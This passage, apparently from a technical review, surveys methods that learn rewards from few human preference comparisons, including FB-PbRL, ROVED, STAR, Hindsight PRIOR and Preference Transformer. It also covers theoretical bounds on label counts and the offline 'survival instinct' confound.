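$$\hat P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z^\top (B(\sigma^1) - B(\sigma^2))}}.$$

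Suppose $B$ had only two numbers, one that rises with spin and one that rises with height, and the two clips averaged (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6). If the person chooses the first clip, training moves $z$ in the direction of the difference, (0.6, −0.4), which raises the reward for spin and lowers it for height. In practice, $z$ has a few hundred numbers, whereas even a small reward network has thousands of weights. With $B$ fixed, finding $z$ is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

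FB-PbRL has no separate reward network, but it still assumes that people judge clips by summed reward. The score $z^\top B(\sigma)$ is the clip's average reward, which ranks equally long clips in the same order as the sum.

With 2,000 scripted comparisons, FB-PbRL averaged 763 out of a possible 1,000 on four tasks with a two-legged walker. The best earlier method averaged 254, and FB-PbRL without the fourth step averaged 533. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. We would expect a small drop like this if the answers only have to locate one vector.

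The recordings in these tests came from an agent that explored for novelty, without a task. Ordinary offline methods struggle with such recordings because they contain little good behaviour to stay close to, but they suit a method that learns how the body moves in general. On recordings with human labels, the results were mixed. FB-PbRL scored 70 against 76 for the older method DPPO on one dataset of a simulated hand turning a pen, and 89 against 75 on another. It succeeded at pressing a button with a robot arm 71% of the time, compared with 70% for LiRE, an older method that arranges clips in a ranked list. The standard deviations were mostly around 10 points, so only the second pen result suggests a real advantage.

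The researchers attribute the weaker pen result to a shortage of recordings for the first step. The recordings' coverage matters as much as their number. In a task where a point moves across a square, FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in the top left corner and 6 when it was in the bottom right, where the point rarely went in the recordings. More comparisons would not have solved this, because the recordings contained too little behaviour from that corner for the networks to learn from or for people to compare.

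The method also requires a lot of computation before the first comparison. The same pretrained networks can be used for many tasks with one robot, so this computation is easiest to justify when people will teach the robot several behaviours. After pretraining, FB-PbRL overtook the best earlier method on the walker tasks in about an hour.

### Leaving only the hard questions to people

A *vision-language embedding* can judge some clips from a description of the task. It converts a picture and a phrase like "open the door" into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists serves as a rough reward. Adding up this reward over each clip gives an answer to any comparison in a few milliseconds.

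These answers are too unreliable to use alone. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the rough rewards from two such embeddings, but the agents achieved no meaningful success on the robot-arm tasks with either one. Their method, ROVED, therefore uses the embedding to answer most comparisons and sends doubtful ones to an *oracle*, which can be a person or a larger model.

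To decide which answers are doubtful, the program calculates how surprising the embedding's answer is to the reward model, as $-\ln \hat P$, where $\hat P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to that answer. It then applies two thresholds. The upper one is fixed at 6.9, a probability of 0.1%, and the lower one changes during training. If the lower threshold were 2, for example, the program would treat the embedding's answers as follows:

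| Probability from the reward model | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Above 14% | Keeps the embedding's answer |
| Between 0.1% and 14% | May ask the oracle, within the label budget |
| Below 0.1% | Reverses the embedding's answer |

The oracle's answers also train small extra layers on top of the embedding, which improves the oracle's later answers. The same layers learn to predict which action led from one image to the next, which helps them adapt as the agent's behaviour changes. Without this second training task, success rose at first and later fell.

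On most of eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers, and on opening a drawer it needed 80% fewer. When ROVED started the drawer task with an embedding already adapted to opening a door, it needed only 2,500 answers to match PEBBLE with 25,000. At the pace of the 2017 labellers, 2,500 comparisons would still take a person more than two hours.

The researchers also chose the budgets by first running PEBBLE with 1,000 to 30,000 answers per task to find out how many it needed. Someone with a new task could not do this without collecting the labels that ROVED is meant to save.

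The main risk is that the embedding and the reward model share an error. The program refers a pair to the oracle only when the two disagree, and the reward model is trained largely on the embedding's labels. If both rank a robot hand that only appears to be grasping an object higher, the program may never refer that pair to the oracle. Having a person check an occasional random pair would help guard against this with few extra labels, although Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing all the oracle's questions at random made learning worse.

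### Limiting confidence when labels are few

Another way to supplement a few answers is to assume that they never justify complete certainty. The standard loss treats them as if they did, because even when the model already predicts an answer correctly, moving the two predicted returns further apart always reduces the loss a little more. With few labels, this encourages overfitting.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, a method presented in 2025, stop this by softening each label. Instead of 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, the targets become $1 - \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The loss is then lowest at a finite difference between the two returns:

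$$\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2) = \ln \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The difference is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, by contrast, increasing the difference always lowers the loss when the label is correct.

Softened labels also work against pseudo-labelling, which makes a model more confident. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, training pulls the prediction for each labelled pair towards 0.99, the lower of SURF's thresholds, so a program that combined the two techniques would probably need a lower threshold.

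STAR's other component reduces the agent's overestimation of action values. An agent that learns from stored experience also estimates the value of actions it has never tried, and it tends to pick those it has overestimated. STAR trains a second value network only on actions in the agent's memory and penalises the policy for departing from actions to which that network assigns high values. On a running task, this reduced the average overestimate to 7%, compared with 25% for the older method MRN and 32% for SURF.

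Softening the labels and constraining the policy both helped. With 100 labels on a window-opening task, the full method succeeded 65% of the time. Success fell to 50% without the softened labels, 41% without the constraint on the policy, and 10% without either. The method adds little overhead, but the user has to choose $\varepsilon$. Larger values worked best on tasks with few labels, but too large a value distorted the reward.

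STAR's main results are gains of 34.8% online and 29.7% offline over earlier methods. The online figure compares STAR's average score of 0.94 on six tasks with MRN's 0.70, where 1 is the score achieved by training on the true reward. SURF averaged 0.43 on the same tasks, below PEBBLE's 0.53, although it had outperformed PEBBLE in its original study.

The 29.7% offline gain that Bai and colleagues report for D4RL is harder to reconcile with the detailed scores, which come from agents trained on human comparisons. STAR's average score was about 5% higher than that of DTR, the strongest earlier method on D4RL, on the maze tasks (58.7 against 55.9) and about 3% higher on the movement tasks (91.5 against 88.7). On a separate set of robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, slightly behind the 79.3 of an older method called IPL.

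## How many comparisons are enough, and what the tests show

Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible reward functions. To reach that limit, every question must split the remaining candidates in half and every answer must be correct. Someone who answers wrongly 10% of the time provides at most $1 - h(0.1) = 0.53$ bits per answer, where $h$ is the entropy formula used for scoring pairs. Ten such answers can distinguish about 40 candidates, and distinguishing 1,024 takes at least 19 answers.

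A reward network has far more possible settings than a few comparisons can distinguish. A small one for the Hopper has about 5,000 weights, so choosing just the sign of each weight would take about 5,000 bits. The agent doesn't need all this information, because many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. Still, if an agent succeeds after ten comparisons, nearly everything it learned must have come from somewhere else, such as recorded behaviour, a pretrained network or settings that the researchers tuned.

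### A guarantee for known features

Counting bits gives the smallest number of answers that could possibly work. To prove that some number is enough, researchers have to make assumptions about the reward and about how people answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the comparisons cover every feature at least a little, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

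$$\text{shortfall} \le C \cdot \frac{\Lambda}{\gamma} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The shortfall is how much less return the learned policy collects than the best policy. The other symbols are:

- $n$: the number of comparisons.
- $d$: the number of features.
- $\delta$: the probability that the guarantee fails.
- $C$: a fixed constant, whose value the theorem does not give.
- $\gamma$: how strongly a difference in reward affects people's answers, in the worst case.
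- $\Lambda$: how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy.

This version of the bound applies to a single choice, such as picking a reply to a prompt, and the version for whole trajectories has the same form. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed.

The bound depends on noise through $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{M} + e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the largest size a reward can have. Starting from $M = 1$, if people became ten times noisier, so that a reward difference of 10 affected their answers as much as a difference of 1 did before, the bound would require about 62 times as many comparisons for the same shortfall. If they became ten times more consistent, it would require almost 190,000 times as many. Very consistent people choose the better option almost every time, so their answers contain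 little information about how much better it is.

Coverage can matter just as much. Suppose a backflip reward has two features, spin and height, and the best policy scores 1 on both. Each comparison uses two clips that differ by one unit in just one feature. If half the comparisons test height, $\Lambda^2$ is $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$. If only 1% do, it is $1/0.99 + 1/0.01 = 101$, and the bound requires 25 times as many comparisons, while if none do, the bound gives no guarantee.

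The guarantee also requires a pessimistic policy. The program finds all the feature weights that are still plausible given the answers, and scores each policy with the weights that rate it lowest. The usual, simpler approach is to fit the most likely reward and then maximise it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions where the simpler approach falls short by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. The pessimistic policy's shortfall on the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. An action that appears in very few comparisons can win them by luck, and a program that maximises the fitted reward may then choose it. Online methods can correct such an error by asking about the agent's new behaviour, which offline methods cannot do.

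They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the way this bound depends on $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$.

### Whether comparisons are harder to learn from than rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent learning from comparisons needs no more practice than one learning from rewards, and only a limited number of human answers. Learning from comparisons seems harder because they contain less information than rewards, since many different rewards can rank two trajectories the same way.

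Their method places a program between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps a set of reward functions that are still plausible. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the program checks whether all these functions roughly agree on how much better it is than a fixed reference trajectory. If they agree, the program returns that difference without asking anyone. If they disagree, people compare the two trajectories many times, and the program converts the results into a reward difference. For example, a trajectory that wins 73% of the time is better by 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The program then discards the reward functions that don't fit this difference.

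The number of answers this takes is at most roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

where $d$ now measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities, and $g$ is the largest error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The length of the agent's practice does not appear in the formula. A learning algorithm that needs ten times as much practice therefore doesn't need more labels for that reason.

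The result depends on knowing that curve. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve could be either of just two possibilities, comparisons may never be enough to identify the best policy. The best policy can also remain undetermined when the answers are perfectly consistent, as in the earlier example of the risky action that might win 9 points or 11.

Repeating the same comparison is a practical weakness. The proof treats each answer about a pair as an independent random draw, but a person who sees the same two clips a hundred times will probably remember their previous answer. Asking a hundred people once each would avoid this, though the program would then measure how opinion divides among them rather than how strongly any one person feels.

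Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace the weighted sum of a few features with a much more flexible model. A *kernel* is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and their theory assumes that both the reward and the environment's behaviour vary smoothly according to a known kernel. In each round, two policies start from the same state and a person gives one answer about the resulting trajectories. Over $K$ rounds, the total shortfall grows no faster than about

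$$K^{\,1 - \frac{(\beta - 1)^2}{2\beta(\beta + 1)}}, \qquad \beta = 1 + \frac{2\nu}{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the total number of state and action inputs, and $\nu$ describes how smooth the functions are. The exponent is always below 1, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. This is the first such guarantee for learning from preferences with the widely used Matérn family of kernels. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of rounds.

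However, the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. With one input and $\nu = 2.5$, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about ten times as many comparisons. The Hopper has 14 inputs, eleven for the state and three for the action. At the same $\nu$, the exponent is 0.98, and halving the bound takes about $10^{15}$ times as many. The bound therefore can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect, though a real learner may do much better than it guarantees.

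### Why the theory gives no budget for a neural network

A deep reward model has no clear value for $d$, because the network learns its features during training, while Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed. Counting all 5,000 weights of a small Hopper network as features would give a very large bound, and there is little reason to think it would be close to the number of comparisons needed to train the network. Zhu and colleagues also note that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest approximating it with existing offline algorithms, or using a penalty that keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour.

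Even with five known features, we can't calculate whether to collect 50 comparisons or 5,000, because the constant $C$ is unspecified. The proofs also assume that people compare summed rewards with a known kind of noise, and the experiments on regret cast doubt on that assumption.

The theory still helps explain why some methods need fewer labels. CRED could learn from six answers because its tasks had only four or five known features. FB-PbRL, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, learns its features without labels before it searches for a single task vector, which brings it closer to the case that the theorems cover. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how many comparisons a method needs.

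### What a scripted teacher can test

Most of those experiments use a scripted teacher, whose answers come from the same reward researchers later use to score the agent. A good result shows that the method can recover a reward function from comparisons of summed reward, but it provides little evidence about whether the method could learn what a person wants from their reactions to a video.

In the human experiment in *Residual Reward Models*, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return in some pairs, whereas a standard scripted teacher would always choose the clip with the higher return. The researchers don't report how many such pairs there were, so we can't tell how common they are. On a task where they were common, a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would lose points on the benchmark.

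The B-Pref benchmark adds several types of error to scripted teachers. Its stochastic teacher chooses between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly when their returns are close. Its mistaken teacher reverses the right answer with a fixed probability, however obvious that answer is. Other teachers skip some pairs, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

A stochastic teacher can make far fewer errors than the term suggests. In Meta-World, the reward can reach 10 per step, and a clip in the residual-reward experiments lasts 50 steps, so its return can reach 500. If two clips have returns of 250 and 255, a difference that a person would probably find hard to see, the stochastic teacher still chooses the better one more than 99% of the time.

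Reversed answers are more harmful, because no reward function can explain them. On the button-pressing task, PEBBLE succeeded 72% of the time with the stochastic teacher. The much lower rates mentioned earlier came from MRN, a newer method, which succeeded 16% of the time with 10% of the answers wrong and 2% with 15% wrong. PEBBLE and MRN are different algorithms and were trained for different lengths of time, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the error type. The two MRN results are directly comparable, and they show that a small increase in wrong answers can sharply reduce success.

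Human error rates are in this range. The contractors who labelled Atari clips in 2018 were wrong 5% to 10% of the time. The ten reinforcement learning practitioners who compared Hopper clips were wrong on 12.8% of pairs, judged by the benchmark's reward. People's mistakes probably don't match those of either simulated teacher, since people can both hesitate over close pairs and consistently value something the benchmark ignores. Consistent disagreement is harder to fix because more labels will not average it out.

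Few researchers have tested label-saving methods on people outside their own team, and the groups have been small. CRED's study had 25 participants, the groupwise study had ten and the residual-reward study had five. Studies this small can show that a method works for some people, but not how much the number of comparisons needed varies from person to person.

### When the recordings do the work

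Offline experiments would have another problem even if people provided every label, because on some datasets the agent performs well whatever the reward is.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on D4RL recordings after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The table gives normalised scores for ATAC, one of the five algorithms they tested:

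| Dataset | True reward | All zeros | Random | Reversed | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 |

On the first dataset, all three wrong rewards produced better agents than the true reward did, and much better agents than copying the recorded actions. Li and colleagues attribute this to two things combined.

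The first is pessimism. An offline agent cannot try unfamiliar actions, so many offline algorithms assume that anything missing from the recordings is bad. The agent therefore learns to avoid actions that would lead to situations outside the recordings, even many steps later. The researchers call this tendency a *survival instinct*.

The second is a bias in the recordings. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, and for the wrong-reward experiments the researchers also removed the final step of each fall. The recordings therefore contain nothing that happens after a fall, and an agent can stay within the situations they cover for 1,000 steps only by staying upright. In the medium dataset, the longest runs also have the highest scores, so an agent that merely avoids falling also hops forwards. The reversed reward penalizes hopping, but the algorithm assigns an even lower value to leaving the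 recorded situations. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average, while agents trained on zero or reversed rewards lasted almost the full 1,000.

Behavioural cloning lacks this long-term caution. It copies the usual action in each state, including actions that lead to a fall later on.

The other two rows of the table show when the reward does matter. The medium-replay recordings come from many different policies, so they include good and bad ways to stay upright, and the agent needs a reward to choose between them. Half-Cheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so the agent can't learn anything about the task from survival. With wrong rewards, it did about as well there as behavioural cloning.

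The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the Hopper medium-replay dataset with all rewards set to zero, ATAC scored 65.7, while IQL scored 16.5 and CQL scored 1.9.

The wrong-reward scores are probably somewhat too high. For each dataset and reward type, the researchers tried up to four pessimism settings and kept the one with the best true score, which someone without access to the true reward could not do. Choosing one of four settings can supply up to two bits of information about the task, as much as two perfect comparisons.

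Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem with an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression. The explanation is simpler in their case. When the reward is zero everywhere, this algorithm becomes behavioural cloning, so it does well whenever the recordings are good enough to copy.

Only five of the 17 datasets checked showed a clear loss, using a threshold of 20%, when an uninformative reward replaced the true one. None of the five Hopper datasets did.

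They nevertheless ran their preference-based method on most of the other datasets too, and the results show what a misleading success looks like. In the following table, 100 is the score with the true reward and 0 is the score of a random policy. A scripted teacher answered the comparisons. The constant reward is the dataset's average reward, given at every step.

| Dataset | Reward learned from comparisons | Constant reward |
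|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 93.6 | 103.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 103.0 | 97.5 |
| Small maze | 93.5 | 12.8 |
| Medium maze | 86.4 | −15.9 |

Only the maze results support the conclusion that comparisons can nearly replace the true reward, though all four results would seem to without the last column. The maze results took 10 comparisons in the small maze and 15 in the medium one, and the constant reward was almost useless in both. The maze recordings show an agent travelling to many random destinations, so copying them doesn't reveal which destination the teacher wants.

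### The control that a low-label claim needs

Researchers who claim success with few comparisons in an offline study should also train the same algorithm on the same recordings with a reward that carries no information about the task, such as zero, a constant or random numbers. They should tune these agents as carefully as the ones trained on the labels. The benefit of the labels is the difference in score between the two kinds of agent. Many studies instead compare the agent trained on labels with one trained on the true reward, but those two can score almost the same even if the labels contributed nothing.

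A reversed reward is less suitable as a baseline, because it still contains information about the task. In the residual-reward experiments, the reward model even learned to make use of a reversed prior. Reversed rewards are more useful for measuring how far a dataset constrains the agent. Li and colleagues propose the formula

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return among agents trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. If $J^*$ is 100 on the normalised scale, the ATAC results give 11.8 for the Hopper's medium dataset and 1.9 for medium-replay. The higher the number, the less the dataset can show about whether a learned reward is any good.

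Yang and colleagues included a zero-reward control when they tested OPRIDE, which showed that ten comparisons added less than two points on the pushing task. Results without such a control are harder to interpret. With ten labels, VOTP scored 66.3 on the Walker2d medium-replay recordings, close to its 72.6 with the true reward. On the D4RL dataset of the same name, with every reward set to zero, ATAC scored 67.2 and IQL scored 15.5. Ten labels without VOTP's extra data scored only 32.4, so the quality of the reward mattered. But a poor reward can be worse than none, so only a zero-reward run with VOTP's own learning algorithm would show how much its labels added.

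A stricter control would keep the whole method, including any pretraining, and shuffle the answers to the comparisons. Any remaining performance would have come from something other than people's preferences. The same control would work for online methods that start with prior knowledge. In a similar check in the residual-reward experiments, agents trained on the prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time.

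Another option is to ask for behaviour that the recordings don't contain, so that copying them can't produce it. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs, each 200 steps long, in which a cart with a hinged pole moved at random. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 steps in the recorded runs, and for 111 after training on preferences. When the preference was for spinning the pole anticlockwise, the average number of steps spent doing so rose from 72 to 190.

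They also ran a pilot study with six participants, who each answered 100 randomly chosen questions about the medium maze. The program then selected comparisons from those answers. The best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and about 30 to 35 for constant rewards. Combining everyone's answers worked better than using most individuals' answers alone. All six participants also taught an agent to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although the recordings contained no complete circle. Six people and two simple mazes are a small sample, but the low scores with constant rewards show that the participants' answers accounted for most of the performance in the medium maze.

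## Working out which moments in a segment earned the preference

*Credit assignment* means working out which moments of a clip led to a person's choice. It could reduce the number of labels needed, because picking out one decisive step from a 50-step clip conveys up to $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, while choosing between two clips conveys at most one bit.

Shorter clips are the simplest way to narrow down the moment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects preferences between complete trajectories, and suggests that unclear credit causes the noise in its results, a problem that shorter segments would resolve. But very short clips are hard to judge, and each one tells the program less. The alternative is to keep the clip as it is and give each step a weight $w_t$, so that the predicted return becomes

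$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. In the earlier example, the answer pushed up the reward of every step in the chosen clip with a strength of 0.27. With the same prediction and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a three-step clip, the pushes are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03, so the first step gets most of the credit.

The weights have to come from somewhere, since comparisons alone leave the division of reward within a segment largely undetermined.

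### Learning the weights from the same answers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, train one network to produce both the rewards and the weights. It is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind language models, which uses a mechanism called *attention* to calculate how much each item in a sequence should contribute to an output. The first part of the network reads the segment in order, so the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. The second part looks at the whole segment at once. For each step $i$ it calculates how much attention to pay to every step $t$, as shares $a_{it}$ that add up to one, and the weight of step $t$ is its average share:

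$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The agent later trains on the rewards alone. The weights influence what the reward model learns, but the agent never uses them.

A reward that depends on history can describe tasks that an ordinary reward, based only on the current state, can't. For example, the Hopper's body may look the same in the first and second rotations of a double backflip, so an ordinary reward can't depend on how many rotations it has completed. Kim and colleagues taught the Hopper to do double backflips with a history-dependent reward model and 300 comparisons, while an agent with an ordinary reward model failed to learn them.

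They also tested the method offline, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset that they answered themselves. The table gives average scores over eight runs:

| Tasks | True reward | Ordinary reward model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

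On at least one of these datasets, the recordings alone do not explain the result. Preference Transformer scored 84.5 on the Hopper medium-replay recordings using IQL. In the survival-instinct experiments, IQL scored only 16.5 on the same recordings with every reward set to zero. The contribution of the weights is less clear because the model with history and equal weights was an older type of network, so the improvement may come partly from the transformer itself.

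In one successful maze run, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal, and in one failed run they rose sharply when it flipped over. That is encouraging, but the network learns the weights only from the answers, so the extra flexibility can be a disadvantage when there are few of them. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Preference Transformer was given 100 scripted comparisons on each of eight Meta-World tasks, and its success rate averaged 34%, against 45% for an ordinary reward model.

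### Weights from predicting what happens next

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from experience that nobody has labelled. They assume that the steps that best predict the rest of a clip also summarise it, and that people attend to such steps when they judge. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds four operations to PEBBLE:

1. Train a *world model*, a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. It learns from the agent's stored experience, starting in PEBBLE's exploration phase.
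2. Run each labelled segment through the world model and record how much attention it pays to each earlier state and action when it predicts the state that follows. The average over the network's layers gives each step a weight $\alpha_t$.
3. Add up the reward model's current rewards for the segment to get its predicted return $\hat G$, and give each step a target reward of $\alpha_t \hat G$.
4. Train the reward model on the usual preference loss plus a penalty for missing the targets.

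For a segment of $T$ steps, the penalty is the mean squared error

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\right)^2,$$

which the program multiplies by a constant $\lambda$ to put it on the same scale as the preference loss.

If the predicted return is 6 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the targets are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. Suppose the reward model gives each step a reward of 2. The errors are then 1.6, 0.2 and 1.4, and the penalty is (2.56 + 0.04 + 1.96)/3 = 1.52. Moving the rewards to their targets removes the penalty and leaves the return at 6, so the model's predictions about the comparison don't change. The penalty thus distinguishes between reward functions that fit the answers equally well.

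### Important moments that are bad

Because the weights are never negative, every target in a segment has the same sign as the predicted return. These targets are wrong for a segment that mixes good and bad moments. Suppose the Hopper lands a flip, stands for a moment and topples over, and the correct rewards are 5, 0 and −4, giving a return of 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the targets are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the penalty pulls the reward for toppling over from −4 towards 0.4. Other comparisons can lower it again, but the two parts of the loss then push the reward in opposite directions.

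The sign of the return is also partly arbitrary, because comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Subtracting 4 from every reward turns 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 into −0.4, −2.2 and −3.4. This segment's return is now −6, and its targets are −3.6, −1.8 and −0.6. The most important step, which used to have the highest target, now has the lowest. The penalty is smaller for the original rewards, so training somewhat favors them, but a network that starts with negative returns could converge to the reversed pattern.

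The penalty is also zero when every reward is zero, so it contains no information about what people prefer. Verma and Metcalf confirmed this by showing that the agent learned nothing when $\lambda$ was so large that the comparisons hardly counted.

### How well Hindsight PRIOR works

Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE and three of its successors on six Meta-World tasks and three DeepMind Control tasks, using scripted labels and five runs per task. They divided each agent's performance by that of an agent trained on the true reward and averaged this ratio over all of training, so the score reflects how quickly the agent learned as well as how good it became.

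| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

About three-fifths of the improvement over PEBBLE on Meta-World came from two tasks, opening a window and sweeping an object into a hole. Four-legged walking showed no improvement, and SURF scored higher on two-legged walking (0.66 against 0.60).

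Every method received the same number of labels on the same schedule, so the evidence that Hindsight PRIOR needs fewer labels is indirect. In a door-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 training steps, while earlier methods took about 550,000. An agent that reaches that level sooner has used fewer labels if it is still receiving them when it does.

Hindsight PRIOR was also less affected by wrong labels. On the window task, the researchers made 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong, and it outperformed PEBBLE at all three error rates. With 20% wrong, it even outperformed PEBBLE with perfect labels. This result comes from a single task, but it is plausible because a penalty that doesn't depend on the labels limits how far a wrong answer can distort the rewards within a clip.

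When Verma and Metcalf gave every step the same weight, so that each target was the segment's average reward, performance was about level with PEBBLE's, so redistribution helps only if the weights are informative. They also trained PEBBLE's reward network to predict the next state, without redistributing any reward. This helped a little, but less than Hindsight PRIOR did, so knowledge of how the environment behaves accounts for only part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain.

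A stated limit of the method is that it assumes the moments that help the world model predict the future are also the ones that matter to the person. That may not hold, since different people may care about different moments. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the world model attended to the moment when the character jumps off a platform towards a rope. A viewer might well notice that moment too, but the model would attend to it even if the viewer cared only about how the character landed.

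The experiments can't test this assumption, because a scripted teacher gives every step equal weight. The improvement must therefore have another cause. Perhaps steps that strongly influence the future also tend to have unusually high or low rewards in these benchmarks. It is an open question whether the method would help as much with human labels.

### The symbol-guided version

An earlier version of the method, described in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), takes weights from two sources. One is again attention during prediction. The other is a separate network that takes both trajectories in a comparison as input and predicts which one the teacher preferred. The program calculates how sensitive that prediction is to each step and makes the values for the rejected trajectory negative. This addresses the case where a clip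 wins only because something went wrong in the other one, which the 2024 method does not address.

The program calculates both sets of weights from *symbols*, which are yes-or-no facts a person would recognise, such as whether the agent is at the left edge of the grid. On an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, the method needed 40 scripted comparisons and PEBBLE needed 96. Weights calculated from raw observations also produced an agent that reached the goal, but the learned reward was less accurate.

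Much of that saving came from getting the sign of the reward right. The agent should lose points until it reaches the goal, but after 40 comparisons PEBBLE had learned positive rewards everywhere, which encourage an agent to keep wandering. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best policy, although the symbol-guided reward was still closer to the true one. If someone knows that a task should end quickly, forcing the rewards to be negative is a much simpler fix than adding a second network.

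### Weights from a demonstration

Gao and colleagues call their own method *search-based preference weighting*. It compares each step of a labelled segment with a recording of an expert doing the task. For every step, the program finds the most similar state and action in the recording, measures the distance $d_t$ to it, and sets

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the most expert-like steps, and a very large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal. The value that worked best was $\tau = 0.7$, which gives steps at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 weights of 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05. The program then fits the reward model to the weighted sum, with no additional loss.

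Gao and colleagues were trying to correct reward models whose rewards vary too little within a segment. On a task where a robot arm closes a box, an ordinary reward model gave almost every step of a segment the same reward, even though the true reward varied a lot. The researchers blame the preference loss, which they say stops separating two segments once the preferred one scores higher. But the loss still separates them, only more weakly as the gap grows. A better explanation seems to be that the loss pushes the predicted reward of every step in a segment equally.

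With one demonstration and 100 scripted comparisons, the method averaged 62% success on the eight Meta-World tasks. The ordinary reward model averaged 45%, and LiRE, the best of the other preference-based methods, averaged 54%, though neither had the demonstration. On the box-closing task, an ordinary reward model succeeded 2% of the time and copying the demonstration succeeded 18% of the time, while the combination reached 47%. On a sweeping task, a reward based only on similarity to the demonstration reached 54% without any comparisons, slightly more than the 50% from combining the two. The combination did clearly better only with 200 comparisons, when it reached 75%.

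Gao and colleagues also put their weights into Hindsight PRIOR's penalty, which allows a direct comparison of two ways to use the same weights. These are the success rates with 200 comparisons:

| Task | No weights | Redistribution penalty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 23.2 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| Pulling a handle | 27.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Turning a dial | 44.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

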